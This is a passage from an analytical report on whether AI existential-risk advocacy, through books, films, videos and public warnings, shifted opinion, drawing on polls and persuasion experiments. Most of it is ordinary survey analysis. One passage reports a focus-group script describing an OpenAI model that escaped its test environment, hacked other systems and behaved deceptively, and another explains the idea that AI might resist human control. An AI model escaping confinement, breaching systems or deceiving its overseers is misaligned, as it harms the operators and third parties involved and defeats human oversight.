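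It would also be hard to decide which mentions to count. The Hindustan Times introduced its article with fears that AI could "wipe out civilization and launch cyberattacks", and only the first is an existential risk. On 14 September, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of the apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. A program that searched articles for words like "doom" would probably count her article as evidence of the advocates' success.

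The CAIS statement has clearly stayed in circulation. AFP's summary of its 2026 explainer describes only the statement, which was then more than three years old, and the publisher of the 2025 book begins its sales description with a 2023 warning from hundreds of AI experts. Because the statement is one sentence long and signed by famous people, a journalist can use it to show quickly that the fear is respectable, but cannot use a 256-page book that way. Its influence on coverage may therefore have outlasted the burst of news in May 2023, though without it journalists would presumably have cited another authority.

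### Film and online video

*The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI and its dangers, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Two MIRI employees appear in it, but MIRI had no other part in making it. The film's team told MIRI that the film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, more than the average documentary sells in its whole run. MIRI had asked its supporters to help make the release a success, so some of the audience presumably already shared its views.

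The 80,000 tickets amount to only about one for every 3,250 American adults. *The Day After* had about a thousand times as many viewers in a single night. MIRI itself wrote that the newer film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass". It has since moved to the streaming service Peacock, where it could find a much larger audience.

Online video is cheaper, and two donors' advisers of a sort have tried to work out how much cheaper. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published *Early work on ”GiveWell for AI Safety”*, named after an organisation that ranks charities by the good they do per dollar. They scored YouTube channels in "quality-adjusted viewer minutes":

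Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divided the result by the cost of the videos, counting the value of unpaid time and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors. They took view counts and video lengths from YouTube. For the share of each video that people watch, they used creators' own data where they could get it and otherwise assumed 33 percent.

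The three Q factors are judgements. Qa is the importance of the audience. A random human scores 1, and Abramovitch suggests that an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Qf is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has long made AI safety explainers. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear. Someone who wants a halt to AI development and someone who wants more safety researchers could therefore score the same video quite differently.

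By this method, good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch compares this with other ways to buy attention, but most of those figures are not adjusted for quality. The adjustment can make a large difference. Abramovitch estimates that Miles's channel has had 31.6 million viewer minutes for about $1 million, or only about 32 minutes per dollar before any adjustment.

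| Way of buying attention | Minutes per dollar | Adjusted for quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels | 150–300 | Yes |
| Robert Miles's channel | about 32 | No |
| Paying people the average world income to watch | 10 | No |
| Paying YouTube to promote existing videos | about 8 | No |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | about 8 (24 for a wealthier audience) | Only in the second figure |

By the unadjusted numbers, Miles's videos still get about four times as much attention as advertising for the same money. That is a good result, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 8 and 300.

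The raw data are uncertain too. One creator, whose TikTok videos had scored 18, replied that Abramovitch had his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten and had put his costs at $24,000 instead of $8,000. His own figures gave a score of 389. Abramovitch accepted that he might have made data errors, but he defended counting the creator's unpaid weeks and raised the cost to $26,000. Combining the creator's viewing figures with Abramovitch's costs gives a score of about 120. The same creator said that viewers watch on average 12 percent of his most popular podcasts. If that is typical, each view of an hour-long interview with Yudkowsky represents about seven minutes watched.

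Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high score partly because everyone he asked named Miles first, and because three people told him they worked in AI safety thanks to the videos. Those are sensible reasons to fund Miles if the aim is to recruit researchers, but they are weak evidence of whether the videos change ordinary voters' minds. Fundraisers may still prefer simpler audience figures. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* promotes a paid programme for twenty video makers by claiming that a dollar buys about 120 viewer minutes.

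### Reach among AI researchers

Advocates have also had trouble conveying their arguments to the people who build AI. Before the book appeared, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* One question was how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The case for expecting a misaligned AI to resist human control depends heavily on this idea.

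Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of the concept, but in the detailed results that figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. At least 37 percent had therefore heard of it, and probably more. The alignment problem was more familiar, with 47 percent knowing it well or fairly well.

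Many of these experts accepted the conclusion without knowing the terminology. About half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent thought that people generally overstate such risks.

Field found that experts who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to call the risks overstated, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation for instrumental convergence was weak (−0.23), and causation could just as easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample also included safety researchers, who tend to be both worried and well read. Field tested the idea more directly by giving each expert a randomly chosen passage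 to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people got far enough for their answers to be useful.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10 percent responded. People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to respond. If so, AI experts as a whole were even less familiar with the concepts than the respondents were.

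### How much a large audience proves

Audience figures are most useful for ruling out possible causes of a shift in public opinion. The book's readers and the film's early cinema audience were too few to shift national opinion on their own. Coxon's warning can't be ruled out this way, because it reached more than 100 million people overnight.

But a large audience does not prove a large effect. Some of those 100 million presumably scrolled past, some lived outside the United States, some reacted as Lennard did, and others had already been worried for years. Audience figures also don't show what people would have seen otherwise. If Soares had turned down a podcast, the host might have invited another critic of AI companies, and listeners might have come away just as worried, or worried about their jobs instead.

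## Opinion polls from 2016 to 2026

Pollsters have asked about AI constantly since ChatGPT came out, but most ask a question only once. Our World in Data notes in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* that comparable figures over many years are rare. For existential risk, the most useful American series comes from YouGov, which polls people who have signed up to take surveys online. Since April 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

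### Three years of one question

The table adds together everyone who answered "very concerned" or "somewhat concerned".

| Interviews | People asked | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

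Concern fell by ten points in twenty months and then recovered. In the first poll, YouGov (2023) found 19 percent of Americans very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. Three years later, YouGov (2026) found 18 and 27 percent, so these two polls alone do not show the temporary fall.

The recovery from 36 percent, which Nanji reported in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, to 43 percent in June 2025 is probably too large to be a fluke of sampling. A simple random sample of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. YouGov has to give some respondents more weight than others so that its panel resembles the country, which raised the margin to 3.8 points in the 2026 poll. That is equivalent to multiplying the variance by about 1.65. If the weights had a similar effect in the two earlier polls, the standard error of the difference between them is

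√(1.65 × (0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,110 + 0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 1,112)) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points, which makes the 95 percent margin 5.2 points. The measured rise was 7 points, so the true rise was probably somewhere between 2 and 12.

Measuring from the lowest poll in a series is likely to show a rise, because the lowest poll is often low partly by chance. However, the March 2025 poll stood at 37 percent, so the December 2024 figure was not an isolated low. By the same calculation, the seven-point fall between November 2023 and December 2024 was also real. The three-point fall during 2023 is about as large as its margin of error, and the two-point rise after June 2025 is well within the margin.

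The polls are not perfectly comparable. The 2023 daily polls covered all adults, and the later ones covered adult citizens. In 2026 the question about extinction came after dozens of others, including some on deepfakes, harmful weapons and conscious machines. In the first poll, the extinction question followed one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another about the pause letter that quoted its phrase "profound risks to society and humanity".

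Critics on social media complained that those earlier questions had primed people to worry, so YouGov checked with the second April poll. The online questionnaire left out the question about intelligence, asked about the pause afterwards, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10 percent did. The total was again 46 percent. With 1,000 respondents, the poll could have missed a priming effect of two or three points, but not one of ten.

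### Concern and campaigning

The YouGov series starts too late to test the effect of the advocacy of March 2023. Its first interviews came five days after Yudkowsky's TIME article and less than two weeks after the pause letter, and nobody asked Americans the same question in February. The 46 percent may already include a rise caused by the letter, GPT-4 or both.

Using AI tools may have made people more concerned. In the second April poll, 63 percent of people who used them somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. But younger people were also much more worried than older people, and they presumably used AI more, so age could explain the difference.

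YouGov (2023) found 43 percent concerned in November, no higher than in April, although Hinton had left Google and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement between the two polls. If these events raised concern, the effect had faded by November or something else had offset it. Over the following year concern dropped to 36 percent, although MIRI had just reorganised to focus on talking to the public and Hinton was giving higher estimates of the danger than before.

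The poll series is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new warning adds to public worry. The warnings may still have had an effect, since concern might have fallen further without them. The first polls may also have been taken when the public was unusually alarmed, and that alarm may then have faded, much as fear of nuclear war did after *The Day After*.

Concern had recovered by the time of YouGov's (2025) June interviews, eleven weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. Soares had announced the book on LessWrong in May, but a forum post is very unlikely to have changed the minds of several million adults.

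Americans were turning against AI more generally in those months. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025 and 47 percent in June. Between March and June, the share who distrusted AI to give accurate information rose from 43 to 50 percent, and more people were very concerned about deepfakes and about losing face-to-face contact. MIRI had not campaigned on any of these issues. The simplest explanation is that people who dislike AI for one reason become more willing to agree with other complaints about it, including that it might kill everyone.

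Fear for jobs does not seem to have driven the change. The share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours to AI barely changed between 2023 and June 2025, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent.

By April 2026 the book had been on sale for more than six months and *The AI Doc* had just opened in cinemas. Concern was two points higher than in June, but the 95 percent margin of error for that comparison is about 5 points, so the true change could be anything from a 3-point fall to a 7-point rise. The polls could not reliably have detected even a 3-point rise, and a rise of that size is far more than the book's readers could have produced.

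Concern also changed considerably within age groups, although the total barely moved. In April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 or over. Three years later the figures were 43 and 44 percent. Because these groups are small, each of the later figures has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, but the drop among the young is too large to dismiss. It is hard to think of a single message that would reassure younger people and worry older ones. Young people may have grown used to chatbots while older people were first hearing about them, but the polls do not test this.

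### The British question

British polls provide an earlier baseline than the American series. In 2016 YouGov began asking Britons to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Five percent chose "robots/artificial intelligence" that year, and 7 percent did in February 2022. When YouGov (2023) asked again shortly after the CAIS statement, 17 percent did. No other cause on the list gained support in the 15 months between the last two polls.

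Tegmark and Russell published their books between 2016 and 2022, when Musk was already famous for his warnings, but the poll figure rose only two points in those six years. The ten-point rise over 15 months is far outside the sampling error of an ordinary national poll, but that period included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as well as the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the CAIS statement. YouGov's explanation mentions both the new products and the warnings.

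The British figures therefore suggest that well-known people could do little to make the public see AI as a possible cause of extinction while most people had never used it. They do not show whether ChatGPT would have had the same effect if no one had warned about extinction. Nor do they show what Hinton and the others would have achieved in 2023 without ChatGPT, because these advocates were warning more loudly, and with better credentials, than anyone had in 2016.

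In the same survey, however, support for government planning was already rising before ChatGPT was released. The share of Britons who wanted the government to prepare realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27 percent in 2016 to 44 percent in 2022 and 64 percent in 2023. Early advocacy may have contributed, but the pandemic would also have made contingency plans of any kind look sensible.

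About one in ten Britons thought human extinction likely in their lifetime, the same as the year before. AI had risen in their ranking of possible causes but was still far behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (38 percent) and pandemics (29 percent).

YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans the same question in August 2025, a month before the book came out, and 16 percent chose AI. Nuclear war again led with 55 percent, and an asteroid also ranked above AI.

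### What the wording does

Polling in the summer of 2025 found that 43 percent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, and that 16 percent thought it one of the most likely ways for humanity to end. The figures are compatible because respondents had to choose between threats in the second question but could worry about all of them in the first.

People can easily tell a pollster that they are "somewhat concerned" about something. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction in April 2023, AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. But 25 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes.

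Naming a cause also makes people more worried. Earlier in the same poll, 43 percent said they were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the general claim that includes it. An AI question that begins by mentioning the end of humanity will therefore probably overstate how many people had the thought before the pollster asked.

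In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a total of 41 percent said they were. The figure for AI a month later was slightly higher. The difference is within the margin of error, but logically the first figure should have been the higher one, because "a technology" includes nuclear bombs as well as AI.

YouGov's main question also has no deadline, so someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity in the year 2900 can give the same answer as someone who expects it within a year. Deadlines greatly affect answers about extinction in general. 18 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely in the next decade, and 51 percent in the next thousand years. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, polled 2,444 Americans on 14 April 2023 to test YouGov's results. It asked separately about extinction within 10 years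 and within 50, which is a better way to find out whether people fear it happening in their lifetimes.

Small changes in wording made little difference when YouGov tested support for a pause on AI development. Its first poll mentioned the pause letter and its reasons, then asked whether people supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69 percent did. In the second poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of the question. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the original wording and 60 percent when the question also quoted critics who thought the letter overstated the risks. Each group had only about 330 people, so these differences could be due to chance.

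The larger difference, between 69 and 61 percent, came from identically worded questions asked about a week apart. YouGov's first interviews took place closer to the letter's release, so some support may have faded as the news aged. Alternatively, the other questions in the second poll, which reminded people of pandemics and world wars, may have made a pause on AI seem less urgent.

Polls report much higher figures when they ask what AI "could" do instead of what it "will" do. In 2023, YouGov found that fewer than half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. The same year, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 76 percent of voters believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Many people who think AI is harmless today can still agree that it could eventually become a threat.

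### September 2026

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, pollsters published a series of startling figures. On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) the next day. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day, put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at about two-thirds and may well describe the same poll. On 18 September, Landymore (2026) wrote in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* about a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. That title goes further than the poll result, since people can think AI could destroy humanity without being terrified of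 it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same day, describes a poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would misuse them. Most wanted companies to slow AI development, not stop it. Harming people is much less extreme than ending humanity, so these figures are not comparable with YouGov's.

The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The poll sampled 1,202 people, according to the Turkish news service Anadolu Agency (2026). Two days later, International Business Times used the figure in a headline, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), though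 nearly half of the concerned respondents were only "somewhat" concerned.

The 28-point gap between this 73 percent and YouGov's 45 percent from April is weak evidence that Coxon and his colleagues alarmed the public, because the polls differed in their wording and in how many respondents were undecided. Eighteen percent of YouGov's respondents answered "not sure", whereas only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Excluding these respondents changes the figures to 54 and 74 percent, which narrows the gap by about 8 points. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end", and an AI Policy Institute poll with wording similar to Quinnipiac's had produced a slightly higher figure three years earlier.

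Quinnipiac repeated one question. In September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March 2026, even though the surge took place over that period. This is weaker evidence against a surge than it seems, because someone can come to fear superintelligence and still find AI useful for writing emails. Quinnipiac published no earlier figure for the survival question, so its 73 percent cannot be used to measure a change.

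Some rise in September is still likely. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports YouGov's interviews for The Economist on 18–21 September, and in the same month YouGov reported growing worry in Britain in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Repeating the exact extinction question with the same sample size as in April could detect a rise of more than about 5 points.

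### Worried voters who vote on something else

None of these questions measures how important people consider AI relative to other issues. The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and six percent put AI among their top two issues.

Even if everyone in that 6 percent expected extinction, nearly four in five of the voters who expected it (21 of the 27 percent) named two other issues. The true proportion is presumably higher, since some voters who put AI near the top must have been thinking about jobs or data centres.

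This is strange if we take the answers literally, because someone who really expects a technology to kill everyone should rank it above the price of petrol. Some voters may think extinction is a long way off, or that no politician can prevent it. Others probably said "likely" in the same way that a quarter of Americans say they are concerned about aliens, and would not act on it.

The intensity of people's concern supports the second explanation. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18 percent were very concerned about AI ending the human race. More people were very concerned about each of the fifteen other possible effects of AI that the survey listed. Deepfakes ranked highest at 63 percent, the replacement of human jobs was at 45 percent, and the reinforcement of societal biases ranked lowest of the fifteen at 37 percent.

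The same was true in Britain just after the CAIS statement. When YouGov asked people what first came to mind about AI, 17 percent mentioned its apocalyptic potential, and 52 percent thought of everyday effects such as those on jobs and society. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Misuse could in principle also cause extinction, but it is not the main danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

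Voters can suddenly start to care about an issue they had ranked low. In a discussion of The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make voters care more about AI and worried that the answer was "a crisis". Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until it happened. If he is right, the advocates may have been building up concern that would matter only after a disaster. The analogy somewhat overstates the advocates' potential influence, because Americans had argued about abortion for half a century and already knew which party to blame.

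### Liberals and conservatives

The clearest change in the American polls is the rise in concern among liberals. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

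Most of this gap may be quite new. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans were concerned, a difference well within the margin of error for groups of that size. The gap between liberals and conservatives could have been larger, since many Democrats are not liberals. Still, when YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to pick the most likely causes of extinction, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats chose AI. Democrats had fewer choices left for AI, because 56 percent of them used one of their three on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans.

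Broader questions about AI also showed little partisan division until recently. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. In early 2026, about two-thirds of the 1,330 adults surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center thought the government had done too little about AI, and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes the difference between the parties as almost nothing. A large survey that year by Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, also found little partisan division over AI on most questions.

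By late September 2026, answers to a general question about AI's risks did differ by party. In YouGov's interviews of 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

Age does not explain why liberals have become more worried than conservatives. Liberals are younger on average, but they were also younger in 2023, when they were no more worried than conservatives, and concern among young people has fallen since then.

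A better explanation is that liberals trust the people in charge less than they did in 2023, when a Democrat was president. Pew found that Democrats and Republicans differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI, even when they were equally concerned about it. Someone who thinks competent regulators will keep AI safe has good reason to worry more after losing faith in the regulators. But Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and most polls showed no sizeable partisan gap for more than a year afterwards. If distrust caused the gap, it did so slowly or only after something else triggered it.

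Liberals may also be extending a wider suspicion of technology to AI. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to worry about technology's effects on the environment (75 percent against 39) and on economic inequality (70 against 44). They were also more likely to worry that a technology would end the human race (46 against 37). Such a suspicion would help explain why the September gap appears in answers about AI's risks in general as well as about extinction.

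Voters also take cues from politicians they like. In mid-September the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said "we need to pump the brakes" on AI, Common Dreams reported. If liberals heard such warnings mainly from their own side, they would have had more reason than conservatives to believe them. Cues can spread quickly, so this explanation fits a gap that opened in a few weeks better than distrust of the administration does. Democratic politicians could also have been speaking up because their voters were already worried.

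The advocates had tried to avoid taking sides, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book had endorsers on both the left and the right. If warnings had raised concern among everyone who heard them, conservatives should have become at least a little more worried over three years. Perhaps the warnings did worry conservatives, but loyalty to an administration friendly to AI companies offset the effect. Or perhaps the warnings mainly affected people whose politics already inclined them to listen. With data only from 2023 and September 2026, we cannot tell whether liberals became more worried gradually or mostly in the days after Coxon resigned.

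## Experiments and before-and-after surveys of persuasion

National polls cannot separate the effect of a warning about AI from the effect of the news around it. Some researchers have therefore surveyed people just before and just after they received a warning, and a few have randomly assigned who received one. Soares himself made the most direct attempt to measure how his and Yudkowsky's argument affects an audience.

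### Soares's talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a public talk of about 13 minutes on the book at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and they could answer the same questions anonymously on their phones before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

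The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, but it can only move from one midpoint to another, and a few people near the middle can shift it to the next.

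Newcomers moved most. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the subject.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the ten self-described experts went up. Two went down, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better appreciate Kestin's objections, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may grasp human values more easily than earlier kinds of AI. The experts may also have heard Soares's case already. Field also gave AI experts warnings to read, and their views barely changed.

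Some of the pattern in the table may be an artefact, because respondents reported their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard an hour of surprising arguments might well decide that they had known little beforehand, and would also be more likely to have raised their estimate.

Random fluctuation is a poor explanation for the overall rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up. If they had been equally likely to go up or down, that would be as unlikely as getting 29 heads in 35 coin tosses. Outside events also could not have had much effect within an hour.

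The larger doubt is whether the changed answers reflect changed beliefs. Respondents had just heard Soares argue that AI would probably kill everyone when they answered his question again. Anonymity reduces the pressure to please him but does not remove it. The study had no control group, such as an audience at a different science talk, to show how much answers change when people are asked the same question twice. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so he had an interest in the result.

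The audience was also unusually sympathetic. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Afterwards 96 percent agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unimpressed. Nobody contacted the audience again, so the rise may not have lasted.

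### Articles, videos and short arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, ran a similar test on less committed people. In late 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and showed each of them one of ten news items about AI, with 50 people per item. Its *Paper Summary* reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

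A second round in April 2023 included Yudkowsky's TIME article. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* reports that the article raised its 50 readers' mean estimate by 11 points, more than any of the six other items. An article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy in the same magazine raised it by only about 4. Trust in TIME can't explain the gap, since both articles had the same publisher, so it is tempting to credit Yudkowsky's bluntness. But the groups were tiny. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 percent margin for the difference between two groups of 50 would be

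1.96 × 20 × √(2 ÷ 50) ≈ 8 points,

which is larger than the gap.

The Observatory also counted people whose "awareness" had increased, meaning that they newly named AI as a possible cause of extinction or ranked it higher. In the first round, this was 40 percent of participants on average. The measure is close to a memory test, because people had to list causes of extinction a few minutes after reading about one. Baseline awareness has also risen. Before seeing anything, about 7 percent of participants named AI in the first round and 12 percent in the second, and the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* later put the figure at about a third. An article that startled readers in 2023 may have less effect on people who have already heard the idea.

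Short written arguments produced much smaller changes. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, describes a survey in which each person read one of eleven arguments and estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment before and after. Twenty percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven was a dummy that was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling.

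That result is a reason for caution about every study without a control group. If people find an irrelevant argument compelling because a survey presents it as an argument, some of the rise at Harvard or in the Observatory's tests could have the same cause. The dummy argument was less effective than most of the real ones at raising estimates, so content had some effect.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. The sample was small, but the reversal matters for predicting the effects of publicity. At Harvard, Soares could reply to each objection, but newspaper articles often include both the warning and a rebuttal, and the rebuttal may come last.

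Results also depend on how researchers ask about the change. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks, and 79 percent reported becoming more concerned. Asking people whether they have changed encourages them to say yes. AI Impacts instead asked people for the same estimate twice, and four in five did not raise it.

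In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found that it made little or no immediate difference. To check that reading could change views at all, they also gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 people who read it and passed a comprehension test became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change than no change, were about 147,000 for effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

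The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk. This may be because participants rated different statements before and after reading. Or the packet may have made them more pessimistic about AI in general without convincing them of its central claim, much as Americans' complaints about AI rose together in the 2025 polls. Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, but for this one they compared readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers instead of with another group's, so they lost the main benefit of randomising.

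### Whether the speaker matters

Advocates often rely on prestige, as with the signatures on the CAIS statement. To find out whether famous names persuade anyone, researchers have to measure the messenger effect, the difference the speaker's identity makes when the message is the same.

In the summer of 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious incidentally tested whether warnings from prominent figures persuade people. It was running dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they hear it, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script told them to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned about them. Liberals found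 this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August groups, Engagious removed the three executives and added a description of a recent incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked into other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had treated as conjecture now seemed real to both conservatives and liberals.

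This looks like good advice for campaigners, but it is weak evidence about messengers. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious gives no participant numbers. Even without the other changes, the test would have compared two different messages, an appeal to authority and an example. The result does suggest that a chief executive's warning is less persuasive than evidence, at least among conservatives.

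Participants in July also supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates who want only those policies may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory thought that trusted outlets persuaded people more. An article in The Economist raised "awareness" in 52 percent of readers, and two Fox News items did so in about 30 percent. More than 80 percent of participants trusted The Economist to some degree, against fewer than 60 percent for Fox News. But the outlets' items were different, so the writing could account for the gap. The participants also came from Prolific, whose users lean liberal, and a more conservative sample might have reversed the order.

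AI Impacts found that the argument from expert opinion, which advocates often use, was the worst of the eleven it tested at raising people's estimates of the risk. One reader of the results suggested that the argument reassured many participants. It mentioned that experts give, for example, a 5 percent chance of extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent before they read anything. If so, the signatories of the CAIS statement were wise to leave out a number.

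In a randomised experiment on a related subject, AI's effect on the environment, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. But few people have strong feelings about an unnamed scientist, so a famous or divisive figure such as Musk could have a larger effect.

### Why some people reject the CAIS statement

Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 Americans on 2 and 3 June 2023, just after the CAIS statement appeared. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated that 59 percent of adults agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. But about 68 percent worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, compared with 71 percent in April, so the statement and Hinton's departure from Google had at most a small immediate effect on everyday worry.

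Later that summer the group asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one:

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
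| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
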